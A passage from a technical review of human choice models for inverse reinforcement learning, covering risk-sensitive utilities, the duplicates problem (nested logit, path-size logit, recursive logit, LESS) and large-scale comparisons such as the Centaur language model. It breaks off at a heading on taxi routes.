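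Because $U$ applies to the total, the best action can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a player can take 50 euros or toss a coin for 150, and $U$ is the square root. With nothing in hand, the sure money has an expected utility of 7.07 and the toss 6.12, so the player takes the money. With 1,000 euros in hand, the figures are 32.40 and 32.77, so the player tosses the coin. The state and the options are the same in both cases. Earlier IRL models give each action a probability that depends only on the current state, so they can't describe this player.

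One way to compute the best policy is to make the running total part of the state. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so Lazzati and Metelli round them to a grid.

They assume that $r$ is known and infer only $U$, leaving learning both for later work. Even when $r$ is known, behaviour in one environment doesn't determine $U$. If $U(0) = 0$, someone who builds the stable tower reveals only that $U(20)$ is at least a fifth of $U(105)$. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can explain the same behaviour perfectly but have no best policy in common once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. A policy that is almost optimal for one utility can also be much worse for the other, so even imitating the person in the same environment can go wrong.

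Observing behaviour in more environments can narrow the set of utilities that fit it. If we could see every optimal deterministic policy for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards, only one $U$ would remain, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. Nobody can collect that much data, so this only shows that the ambiguity can be removed in principle. For a finite set of environments, Lazzati and Metelli provide one algorithm that checks whether a proposed utility fits the behaviour and another that searches for a utility that does.

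They also asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a five-step game with four levels. At each step, a player could stay and collect the level's payment, collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up, or collect double with a one-in-five chance of dropping down. Each participant chose an action for 33 combinations of level, step and money earned so far. Ten of the 15 gave answers that varied with the money already earned. This supports the idea that behaviour depends on history, though a few careless answers would also put someone in this group.

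A further comparison tests the form of $U$. For each candidate utility, Lazzati and Metelli calculated how far the participant's strategy fell short of the best possible one, as a percentage of the best expected utility:

| Utility of the total | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Straight line (indifferent to risk) | 28% |
| Square root (cautious) | 13% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |
| Each person's own, measured with single gambles | 22% |

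The personal utilities came from a standard method in which participants stated, for each of eight sure amounts between 10 and 2,000 euros, what chance of winning 5,000 euros they would find equally good. If people weigh probabilities correctly, that chance is the utility of the sure amount on a scale from 0 to 1.

The square root did best on average, which suggests that most participants were cautious. Surprisingly, this single utility beat the ones measured for each participant. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't carry their attitude to single gambles over to a sequence, and that the square root may suit this small game better than it would suit other games. Results differed a good deal between participants. For participant 10, the personal utility left a shortfall of 2%, against 25% for the square root. Two participants' behavior fitted all four utilities almost perfectly, so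 it revealed almost nothing about their attitude to risk.

The model has no noise term and assumes the person finds the best policy exactly. The algorithms allow for mistakes only by accepting utilities under which the person's policy is slightly worse than the best one.

### Comparing whole distributions

Distortion risk measures reweight a gamble's probabilities, as CPT's weighting function does, but don't use a utility function to transform its outcomes. They average the outcomes with weights that depend on rank, from worst to best. CVaR is one example, and CPT for gains is another when $a = 1$.

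*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) uses distortion measures in a method that treats the reward itself as random. For example, the same grip on a fragile object might succeed one day and break it the next. Methods that match average returns can't distinguish between two reward distributions with the same average but very different worst cases.

When learning the reward, Wu and colleagues compare the demonstrator with the learned policy by first-order stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every threshold, its total reward is no more likely to fall below that threshold. Everyone who prefers more reward to less would then choose the dominant policy, whatever their attitude to risk. The method searches for rewards that come as close as possible to making the demonstrator dominant. It measures the violation by

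$$\int \big[F_E(z) - F_\pi(z)\big]_+ \, dz,$$

where $F_E(z)$ and $F_\pi(z)$ are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learned policy earn at most $z$, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

Suppose the demonstrator builds the stable tower and the learned policy builds the unstable one. For any amount between 20 and 105 points, the probability of earning no more than that amount is 1 for the demonstrator and 0.8 for the learned policy. The violation of dominance is therefore 0.2 × 85 = 17 points. One way to reduce it is to infer that the 105 points are worth less than they seem. Dominance is a strict requirement, since a cautious person can prefer the stable tower even though a bolder one would not. Enforcing it may therefore change the inferred reward more than it should.

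The method does not infer the person's attitude to risk, because the analyst chooses in advance the distortion measure that the policy update maximises. By default, this is the average of the worst 5% of returns. Wu and colleagues describe risk sensitivity mainly as a means of learning the reward distribution. They report that the method recovered informative reward distributions from synthetic and neurobehavioural data and matched or beat earlier methods on simulated robot control.

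Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach, inferring the risk attitude from known losses. Their method starts with a finite list of candidate distortion functions and gives each the same probability. The list can include functions that penalise spread itself, which coherent measures exclude. The person then makes a series of choices between two portfolios with stated probabilities of loss, and after each choice the method updates the candidates' probabilities using Bayes' rule. It allows for noisy answers, since people get tired or hardly care which portfolio they get.

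Liu and colleagues prove that for any two candidates that are not multiples of each other, there is a question whose answer differs between them. The method chooses each question based on the earlier answers, and its error falls almost exponentially with the number of questions.

The towers show how much the choice of question matters. Suppose a person is either risk-neutral or cautious, where a cautious person considers only the worst half of cases, and both types choose by softmax with $\beta = 0.2$. The unstable tower is worth 21 points to a risk-neutral person and nothing to a cautious one. If the stable tower pays 20 points and the person builds it, the probability that they are cautious rises from 0.5 to 0.69. If it pays only 10 points and they build it, the probability rises to 0.90, because a risk-neutral person would seldom give up 11 points but could easily give up one by mistake.

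Every loss in these questions is an amount of money, and a distortion measure treats a loss of 10 as twice as bad as a loss of 5. If someone's dislike of losses grows faster than the losses do, the method will attribute the extra caution to how they weigh probabilities, and asking more questions will not correct this.

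## Similar options and the LESS model

Another objection to Boltzmann rationality concerns similar options. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960, a year after Luce published his choice axiom. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) retells it with buses and a train.

Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time when the alternative is a red bus, and also half the time when the alternative is a yellow bus. Now suppose both buses run on the same route at the same time. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so we would expect them to still take the train half the time and to split the rest between the buses. But Boltzmann rationality can only fit the earlier choices if all three options have the same reward, so it predicts that the commuter will take each a third of the time.

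Economists call this the duplicates problem. If we read the model in terms of hidden tastes, the extra bus passengers come from assuming that the commuter's taste for each bus is independent of their taste for the other, so adding a second bus gives them another chance to prefer a bus.

Route choice presents the same difficulty. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, describe two routes with equal travel times, the second of which splits in two for a short stretch. Boltzmann rationality gives each of the three resulting paths a probability of one third, however short the stretch is. If the stretch is very short, the probabilities should be close to 50% for the first route and 25% for each version of the second.

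### Nested logit

Ben-Akiva's nested logit, from 1973, sorts similar options into groups called nests and gives the members of a nest a hidden taste in common. The person in effect chooses a nest and then an option within it. For a nest $m$ and an option $x$ in it,

$$P(m) = \frac{\big(\sum_{y \in m} e^{\beta r(y)/\kappa}\big)^{\kappa}}{\sum_{m'} \big(\sum_{y \in m'} e^{\beta r(y)/\kappa}\big)^{\kappa}}, \qquad P(x \mid m) = \frac{e^{\beta r(x)/\kappa}}{\sum_{y \in m} e^{\beta r(y)/\kappa}}.$$

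The parameter $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the hidden tastes for two options in the same nest is $1 - \kappa^2$. With equal rewards and the two buses in one nest, the train's probability is $1/(1 + 2^\kappa)$. When $\kappa = 1$, the model is Boltzmann rationality and this probability is one third. It rises to 41% when $\kappa = 0.5$ and is close to one half when $\kappa$ is near zero.

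Within a nest, the person behaves as if the rationality parameter were $\beta/\kappa$. Suppose one bus is better than the other by 0.3 and $\beta = 1$. Boltzmann rationality predicts that 57% of bus passengers take the better bus. With $\kappa = 0.1$, nested logit predicts 95%, which is sensible, because passengers have little other reason to prefer one bus to the other.

IIA still holds inside a nest but fails between nests. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) gives an example with six routes in two nests of three. Closing the most popular route raises the probability of each remaining route in its nest by 151% and of each route in the other nest by 93%. Under Boltzmann rationality, all five probabilities would rise by the same percentage.

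The analyst has to decide which options belong together, and Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire knew of no technique for finding the best grouping from data. Many routes also don't fit into a single group, since a route may share a bridge with one route and a stretch of motorway with another. Cross-nested logit allows for this by letting an option belong to several nests to different degrees.

### Path-size logit

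Path-size logit, another proposal by Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, needs no nests. It keeps the Boltzmann formula but gives less weight to a route that shares its roads with others. The path size of route $i$ is

$$PS_i = \sum_{k \in i} \frac{l_k}{L_i} \cdot \frac{1}{N_k},$$

where $l_k$ is the length of road segment $k$, $L_i$ the length of the route and $N_k$ the number of routes that use the segment. A route that shares nothing has a path size of 1, and each of $n$ identical routes has a path size of $1/n$. In the simplest version, the model multiplies each route's exponential by its path size. More generally, it raises the path size to a power that the analyst estimates.

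Suppose all three routes are 10 km long and two of them share 9 km. Each of these two has a path size of 0.9/2 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the separate route has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.55 + 0.55), or 48%. As the overlap falls to zero, this probability falls smoothly to one third.

Researchers have proposed several other path-size formulas. Bierlaire and Frejinger (2005) found that all the published formulas except the original corrected for overlap in counter-intuitive ways. *The path size factor revisited* derives a new one, partly by simplifying nested logit. This formula performed about as well as the original when fitted to data from two real road networks, and it made better predictions for artificial networks.

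Path size depends on which routes the analyst counts. If the analyst adds a 40 km detour that nobody would take but that shares 8 km with the separate route, the separate route's path size falls from 1 to 0.6 and its probability from 48% to 35%, though nothing has changed for travellers. *Path Size Logit route choice models* deals with this by counting each route towards the overlap in proportion to how likely people are to choose it.

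### Road routes in a Swedish town

On a real road network there are too many routes to list. Recursive logit, which Fosgerau and colleagues introduced in 2013, avoids the list by modelling each turn as a choice. It is maximum causal entropy applied to roads, without discounting. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, explain that the soft Bellman equations become easy to solve here. If we write $z_s = e^{\beta V^{\text{soft}}(s)}$, they turn into the linear system

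$$z_s = \sum_a e^{\beta r(s,a)}\, z_{s'} \quad \text{with } z = 1 \text{ at the destination},$$

where $s'$ is the place that action $a$ leads to. A computer can solve such a system quickly even for thousands of roads. One oddity is that the model gives some probability to going round in circles. In a network of four junctions that Zimmermann and Frejinger work through, about 3% of trips pass the same junction twice.

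Recursive logit gives the same probabilities as Boltzmann rationality over all possible routes, so it also has the duplicates problem. Mai and colleagues' nested recursive logit solves this by letting the scale of the hidden tastes, $\sigma_s$, differ from place to place. The equations are the same as in Bui and colleagues' weighted entropy, but here they are meant to stop near-copies from attracting extra drivers. If a junction's exits lead to almost the same road, a small $\sigma_s$ shrinks the bonus for having several of them. With three routes, two of which share most of their length, the result is exactly nested logit. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (2023) applies the approach outside transport. It represents each combination of items a person might choose as a path through a graph, so that similar combinations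 can have correlated hidden tastes.

Mai and colleagues tested the model on 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, where the network has 7,459 road segments. They couldn't estimate a separate scale for every segment, so they made the scale depend on travel time, the number of exits and link size. Link size is the recursive counterpart of path size and measures how much traffic a segment is expected to carry. They also tried link size as a penalty in the reward, which gave four models. They fitted each model on 80% of the trips and tested its predictions on the rest, over 40 random splits. The prediction error is the average negative log-probability of the route a driver took.

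| Model | Error on new trips | Cost of a left turn | Cost of each extra segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 3.392 | 0.37 | 0.165 |
| Nested recursive logit | 3.336 | 0.37 | 0.139 |
| Recursive logit with link size | 3.252 | 0.35 | 0.115 |
| Nested recursive logit with link size | 3.204 | 0.35 | 0.105 |

Both corrections for similarity improved prediction, and they worked best together, but the improvement was modest. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the route a driver took rose from 3.4% under the first model to 4.1% under the last.

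The last two columns divide the fitted penalties by the penalty for one unit of travel time, which makes them comparable across models. The left-turn penalty hardly changes, but the penalty per road segment, which Mai and colleagues included to penalise crossings, falls by 36% between the first model and the last. Part of what looks like a preference for few crossings under recursive logit may therefore be a side effect of how routes overlap. Nobody knows the drivers' true preferences, so the main reason to trust the last model's estimate more is that it predicts better. All the new trips were on the same network, so the test doesn't show which estimates would carry over to another town.

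The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation, because the equations are no longer linear when the scale varies. Zimmermann and Frejinger report that in a study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 segments, recursive logit took an hour to estimate and nested recursive logit took 336 hours.

### The attribute rule

Gul and colleagues change Luce's axiom itself. In their attribute rule, an option is a bundle of attributes. The person first chooses an attribute from those on offer, using Luce's formula, and then chooses among the options that have it:

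$$P(x \mid C) = \sum_{q} \frac{w_q}{\sum_{q'} w_{q'}} \cdot \frac{s_q(x)}{\sum_{y \in C} s_q(y)}.$$

Here $w_q$ is the desirability of attribute $q$, $s_q(x)$ is the degree to which option $x$ has it (often just 0 or 1), and the sums over $q$ and $q'$ include every attribute that at least one option in $C$ has. If no two options share an attribute, this is Luce's rule.

Suppose "bus" has a desirability of 3 and "train" 2. A person choosing between one bus and the train picks the bus 60% of the time. With three buses, the person still chooses "bus" 60% of the time and then picks one at random, so each bus gets 20% and the train stays at 40%. Under Luce's rule, the train's share would fall to 18%.

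Options can also overlap in part. Gul and colleagues give the example of a large airline that flies to two destinations a traveller likes equally, and two small airlines that each fly to a different one of them. When the traveller chooses between the large airline and one small one, the large airline gets 75% of the trips, because it gets all the trips to one destination and half the trips to the other. When all three are available, it gets half the trips to each destination. Luce's rule, fitted to the choices between the large airline and each small one, predicts that it would get 60% of all trips.

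The rule also applies to sequences of choices. Suppose someone can eat at home or go through a door into a food hall with three stalls, and likes all four meals equally. The attribute rule and maximum causal entropy with $\beta = 1$ both predict that they will eat at home 25% of the time. If the hall gets a second door that leads to only two of the stalls, the attribute rule still predicts 25%, since the door adds no new meal. Maximum causal entropy now counts six paths instead of four, so its prediction falls to 17%.

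Gul and colleagues insist that attributes belong to the person rather than to the object. Two buses are duplicates if replacing one with the other doesn't affect how often the person chooses anything else, so buses of different colours may not be duplicates for someone who cares about colour. If the options are varied enough, an observer can work out the attributes and their desirabilities from the choices alone.

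But the rule is so flexible that it predicts little unless someone restricts the attributes. Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule describes someone who maximises a reward with a random hidden part, and that attribute rules can approximate the choices of any such person, whatever the correlations between the hidden parts.

### Deriving LESS

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, restrict them for use in robotics. They point out that duplicates are unavoidable when people choose movements, because the possible trajectories form a continuum and each has countless near-copies. Some trajectories have more near-copies than others, and a path that squeezes between two obstacles has relatively few.

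They begin by treating the whole list of a trajectory's features, $\phi(\xi)$, as its single attribute, with desirability $e^{\beta R(\phi(\xi))}$. For a finite set of trajectories, the attribute rule becomes

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\phi(\xi))}}{\sum_{\phi} e^{\beta R(\phi)}} \cdot \frac{1}{n(\xi)},$$

where the sum runs over the distinct feature lists and $n(\xi)$ is the number of trajectories with the same features as $\xi$. Exact duplicates now share the probability of one option. However, two paths that differ by a millimetre usually have slightly different features, so $n(\xi)$ is nearly always 1 and the formula is Boltzmann rationality again.

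Bobu and colleagues therefore replace the exact count with a soft one, in which a trajectory $\xi'$ counts for more the closer its features are to those of $\xi$:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{\beta R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s(\xi, \xi')\, d\xi'}, \qquad s(\xi, \xi') = \frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(\xi) - \phi(\xi')\|^2}{2h^2}\Big).$$

The denominator in this model, LESS, is a kernel density estimate. It places a bell curve of width $h$ on the features of every trajectory and adds up the curves' heights at $\phi(\xi)$. In practice, a sum over a sample of trajectories replaces the integral. Dividing by this density works much like multiplying by a path size, except that overlap means having similar features rather than using the same roads.

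Gul and colleagues' theorems don't cover LESS, the soft version of their attribute rule. Adding an exact copy of an option leaves the probabilities of unrelated options unchanged under the attribute rule, but under LESS the copy also increases the density around its near neighbours, so the other probabilities shift slightly.

### The bandwidth

The width $h$, called the bandwidth, determines what counts as similar. Suppose there are four equally good paths described by one feature, which is 0 for the left path and 10, 10.5 and 11 for the three paths on the right.

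| Bandwidth $h$ | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the left path | 25% | 46% | 39% | 25% |

LESS gives a different answer from Boltzmann rationality only if the bandwidth is wider than the gaps within a cluster but not much wider than the gaps between clusters. If the bandwidth is so small that no two paths count as similar, or so large that all four do, every path has the same density and the two models agree.

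To choose $h$ automatically, Bobu and colleagues take a sample of trajectories and maximise

$$\sum_{\xi} \log \sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi').$$

The formula is meant to find the width that best describes how the sample is spread out. But as printed, the inner sum includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, $1/(h\sqrt{2\pi})$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. The formula therefore has no finite maximum, and following it literally would reduce the model to Boltzmann rationality. Density estimation usually avoids this problem by leaving each trajectory out of its own sum. For the four paths above, this gives an $h$ of about 6 and a probability of 39% for the left path, although four paths are far too few for a reliable estimate.

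### A choice of paths round an obstacle

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose a short path across a grid while avoiding an obstacle in the middle. To account for any preference people had for one side, a control group saw two good paths, one on each side of the obstacle, that were mirror images of each other. A test group saw the same two paths and two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns. Both groups also saw a bad path through the obstacle, as an attention check. Of the 80 people recruited, 3 failed the check, which left 40 in the control group and 37 in the test group.

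In the control group, 47.5% chose the left path. Each model's prediction for the test group follows from this figure if the three right-hand paths are equally good. The control odds of left against right are 19 to 21, or 0.905, so Boltzmann rationality predicts that 0.905/(0.905 + 3), or 23%, of the test group will choose the left path. LESS treats the three right-hand paths as one option and predicts 47.5% again. The actual figure was 41%.

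A chi-square test checks whether an observed split is further from a prediction than chance would explain. The split differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction ($\chi^2 = 6.27$, $p < 0.05$) but not from the LESS prediction ($\chi^2 = 0.72$, $p = 0.4$). Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a model is right, so Bobu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which gives the largest error a prediction could plausibly have. With two options, the results imply an error of at most 16 percentage points for LESS and 28 for Boltzmann rationality. Both models predicted an even split among the right-hand paths, but people slightly favoured the path closest to the edge of the grid. When the test covers all four paths separately, the split again differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction ($\chi^2 = 9.72$) but not from the LESS prediction ($\chi^2 = 5.76$, $p = 0.12$), although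 the p-value for LESS is lower than before.

With only 37 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who go left is wide, from about 26% to 57%. The chi-square tests also treat the control group's 47.5% as exact, though it comes from only 40 people. If we allow for sampling error in both groups, the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction rises from about 0.01 to about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold for rejecting a model. Fitting nested logit to the two groups, with the right-hand paths in one nest, gives a $\kappa$ of 0.26. This is closer to LESS, which here corresponds to $\kappa = 0$, than to the Boltzmann value of 1, but the confidence interval includes both.

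The study also doesn't test what is new in LESS. To calculate its prediction, Bobu and colleagues set the density at 1 for the left path and 3 for each path on the right, without a kernel or a bandwidth. The attribute rule makes the same prediction if "left" and "right" are the attributes. The result is therefore moderate evidence that people treat similar paths as one option, and it supports the older repairs as much as it supports LESS.

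### The preference implied by 41%

Suppose a system has data only from the test group and must infer $\theta$, the extra reward for going left, with $\beta = 1$. The calculation is the same as for the earlier fork, which also had one path on the left and three on the right. Boltzmann rationality gives $\theta = 0.73$, so people seem to prefer the left path to any single path on the right, with odds of about 2 to 1. LESS counts the right-hand paths as one option and gives $\theta = -0.36$, so people seem to prefer the right.

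The two models agree when there is one path on each side, so the control group gives a value for comparison. That value is $\log(0.475/0.525) = -0.10$, or almost no preference. The LESS estimate is closer to it, and the Boltzmann estimate has the wrong sign.

With so few people, each estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.65. The LESS estimate is therefore consistent with no preference. The Boltzmann estimate is just larger than the margin, so a system using that model would report a preference for the left that the control group doesn't show.

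### How density changes the strength of evidence

The same effect makes some demonstrations count for more than others. Suppose there is one path on the left of an obstacle and nine similar ones on the right. One candidate reward gives the left side 2 points and the right side none, and the other does the reverse. They start out equally probable, and $\beta = 1$. Here is the posterior for the correct candidate after one demonstration:

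| The person prefers and takes | Boltzmann | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| The left path | 97% | 88% |
| One of the right-hand paths | 64% | 88% |

Under Boltzmann rationality, a reward that makes one right-hand path attractive does the same for its eight neighbours, which get most of the extra probability. A demonstration of that path therefore hardly distinguishes the candidate rewards. The left path has no neighbours, so choosing it looks very informative under this model. Bobu and colleagues say that the Boltzmann model under-learns where trajectories are dense and over-learns where they are sparse. That criticism assumes that people behave as LESS predicts. If people were in fact drawn to the side with more paths, going left would be stronger evidence.

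Bobu and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where a robot had to learn whether to stay close to each of two objects or keep away from them. They generated demonstrations from each model, using eight true rewards and 150 random seeds, which made 1,200 sets of demonstrations per model. They then inferred the reward from every set with both models. For both LESS and Boltzmann demonstrations, the true reward got a higher posterior probability when inference used the model that had generated them ($p < 0.001$ in each case).

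We should expect this symmetry, since Bayesian inference does best on average when its likelihood is correct. The simulation therefore shows that choosing the right model matters, but it is no evidence that LESS is the right one. The case for LESS depends on the study of the 77 people who chose paths around an obstacle.

One of the simulated sets of demonstrations shows how Boltzmann inference can be right by luck. Most of the demonstrations kept away from both objects and lay in a sparse region, while two others passed close to the lower object and lay in a denser one. LESS divided its posterior between avoiding both objects and avoiding only the upper one, which was reasonable given the mixed evidence. The Boltzmann model gave almost no weight to the two demonstrations in the dense region and inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid both objects. This was correct, but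 if those two demonstrations had been the ones in the sparse region, the model would have inferred the wrong answer with equal confidence.

### A robot arm carrying coffee

In the last experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm with seven joints by hand to show it how to carry a mug of coffee. In one task they had to keep the mug close to the table, in another away from a laptop, and in a third away from their own body.

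For an arm like this, a system has to estimate the denominator of either model from a sample of trajectories. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, and inferred the reward from each. They measured how much the ten posteriors differed using the KL divergence between every pair.

With one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model. In the laptop task, its results varied significantly less at sample sizes of 10, 30 and 100, but not at 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task. In the task of keeping the mug away from the body, the models differed only at 1,000 trajectories, perhaps because those demonstrations were more ambiguous. LESS probably has this advantage because a small sample may happen to contain many near-copies of one movement. The Boltzmann model counts each copy separately in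 its denominator, while LESS gives them roughly the weight of one movement.

When Bobu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, the result reversed, and LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model. They suggest that a group of 12 will usually include a few demonstrations in sparse regions, and that these dominate the Boltzmann posterior whichever sample is used. In the laptop task, disagreement under both models approached zero as the samples grew.

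A system that ignored the demonstrations and always reported its prior would be perfectly consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Since nobody knew the participants' true rewards, the study can't show which model was closer to them. Bobu and colleagues also leave open whether the Boltzmann model might be preferable when there are many varied demonstrations. LESS is most clearly useful when a system has only one demonstration and can sample at most about a hundred alternatives.

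### Similarity and the choice of features

LESS depends on its features more than Boltzmann rationality does. If an analyst records one feature in centimetres instead of metres, the Boltzmann model can compensate with a weight a hundred times smaller. Under LESS, differences in that feature count a hundred times as much in the distance between trajectories, and this can change which ones look alike.

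The features also have to include whatever people use to tell options apart, even if it doesn't affect the reward. In the obstacle study, the instructions covered only the path's length and the obstacle. If LESS used just these two features, the four good paths would be exact duplicates and each would get 25%, far from the 47.5% in the published prediction. That prediction needs another feature to separate left from right, such as the path's average position.

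Bobu and colleagues tested the effect of missing features by simulating people who judged similarity partly by average position, a feature missing from the robot's model. LESS still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model did. They advise caution about this result, because if a missing feature made every option look distinct to the person, the person's choices would approach the Boltzmann model. A system can also compare trajectories directly, without features, but then it treats all differences in movement as relevant.

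Neither approach involves asking the person which options seem similar. The automatic bandwidth depends only on how the trajectories are spread out, so it would be the same for someone who sees three paths as one option and someone who sees them as three. Nested recursive logit has an advantage here because it estimates the noise scales from what drivers did. Even with plenty of data, though, it may be unclear how people perceive similarity. Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2021) report in *Perception of overlap in multi-modal urban transit route choice* that earlier research on urban public transport had reached no firm conclusion about how travellers perceive overlapping routes. Overlap might even attract them, since someone who misses one tram can take another line along the same stretch.

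## Which model predicts people better

The yellow-light, cup-stacking and obstacle studies each targeted one known weakness of Boltzmann rationality and had fewer than a hundred participants. To find out which model predicts people best in general, researchers have to fit rival models to many more choices and score them on held-out ones.

Whether the experimenters knew the reward or fitted it also matters, because a fitted reward can make a wrong choice model look right, as it did at the fork with four paths.

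### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

The largest comparison concerns risky choices. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier data set. Each problem offered two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities, and one randomly selected choice determined what a participant earned. The researchers fitted each theory to about 9,000 problems and tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so.

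They knew the payoffs but fitted how much people valued them. In the simplest theories, the probability of choosing gamble $A$ is

$$P(A) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)\Big),$$

where $x_i$ are the payoffs and $p_i$ their probabilities. If $u(x) = x$, this is Boltzmann rationality with money as the reward. If $u$ can be any curve, it is expected utility theory, or Boltzmann rationality with a fitted reward. Prospect theory also replaces each $p_i$ with a fitted weight. Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to learn these curves, which predicted better than any of the formulas that theorists had proposed.

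| Model | What it can fit | Unseen problems where it picks the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Values and probability weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two value curves and two weighting curves, mixed according to the problem | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Any dependence on the two gambles | 84.81% |

Allowing for distorted probabilities therefore gets only about nine more problems right in every thousand. The fitted probability curve overweighted low and medium probabilities, but much less than prospect theory usually assumes. Boltzmann rationality predicts risky choices badly if we assume that people value money in proportion to its amount, but with a fitted value curve it predicts them almost as well as prospect theory.

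A bigger improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the gamble it competes with. Neither Boltzmann rationality nor CPT with a softmax allows this, because both give each gamble a fixed value regardless of the alternative. Both models therefore require odds to multiply. If people choose $A$ over $B$ with odds of 2 to 1, and $B$ over $C$ with odds of 3 to 1, the models predict that they choose $A$ over $C$ with odds of 6 to 1. The unrestricted network doesn't have this constraint, and its better predictions suggest that people's choices violate it.

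The mixture of theories shows where the older models go wrong. It has two value curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one with loss aversion, and two weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities undistorted and one that exaggerates small ones. The model blends the curves according to features of the two gambles, such as their largest and smallest payoffs. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model doesn't use the curves and predicts a fixed share of mistakes. On Peterson and colleagues' main measure, the mean squared error of the predicted share of people choosing $A$, the mixture did slightly better than the unrestricted network. People seem to show the patterns of prospect theory in some problems and not in others.

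### Competitions and the amount of data

Before this experiment, the main large tests were choice prediction competitions. The organisers publish people's choices on some problems, and entrants submit models that predict choices on problems they haven't seen. A model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) had done best in recent evaluations. It adds the average payoff of each gamble to the results of four kinds of mental simulation, some of which consider both gambles together. In a later tournament, Plonsky and colleagues (2019) found that the best predictions came from machine-learning systems that used behavioural theories as inputs.

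The ranking depends on how much data there is. Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST beat all the other models when they fitted the models to only a small part of the data, but fell behind the unrestricted network as the data grew. General machine-learning methods had predicted poorly on earlier data sets, which had fewer than 300 problems. The amount of data matters for reward inference because a robot usually has a handful of demonstrations from its user rather than thousands of choices.

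The same reversal happened within prospect theory. CPT predicted better than the original version with small samples and slightly worse with large ones. Unlike CPT, the original version can overrate a gamble that splits one chance of a prize into several smaller chances. The large-sample result may mean that people sometimes overrate such gambles too, though the difference was small.

These scores describe the average choice of a group. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the models to individual participants, the mean squared error on new choices was 0.058 for the mixture and 0.063 for the best standard formula of prospect theory. The predicted probabilities were therefore typically off by about 0.24 and 0.25, respectively. Most of this error probably comes from the unpredictability of single choices, which no model can remove.

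### Centaur

Recent work goes further and predicts choices without a theory of how people make them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contained over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The experiments covered gambles, memory, learning and planning. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1, trained only a small number of added parameters, and held back 10% of the participants for testing.

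Centaur was compared with models that specialists had built for each kind of experiment, including a prospect theory model for risky choice. The average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for the specialist models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means the typical probability given to what a person did was 64% under Centaur and 57% under the specialist models. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. It also did better in a learning task with a new cover story about magic carpets, where it scored 0.51 and the specialist model scored 0.61.

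Critics dispute what these scores mean. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) retested the model on four tasks where it had done especially well. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialist models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and also when they were replaced by an order to answer "J" every time. A system that followed this order would have predicted people badly. On two of the tasks, Centaur beat the specialist models when its input contained only the sequence of earlier choices. It scored best with the original instructions, so it did make some use of them.

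Centaur's lead may come partly from patterns in people's responses that are unrelated to the options and that the specialist models leave out. For example, a participant may tend to press the same key several times in a row. A model that has learned this habit can predict the next key without using any information about what either key stands for. This improves prediction but doesn't show how people weigh rewards.

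Another critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that Binz and colleagues never tested the model severely and that nothing in it reflects the basic limits of the human mind. Bowers and his colleagues report in the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Binz and colleagues, by contrast, found that people responded more slowly where Centaur's predictions were less certain, and that its uncertainty matched response times more closely than the specialist models' did.

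Whoever is right, Centaur can't replace Boltzmann rationality in reward inference, because it has no reward parameters $\theta$ to infer from observed choices. It can help indirectly by showing how predictable people are. In a case study, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple model did not, and used them to improve the simple model until it predicted as well as Centaur.

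### Taxi routes

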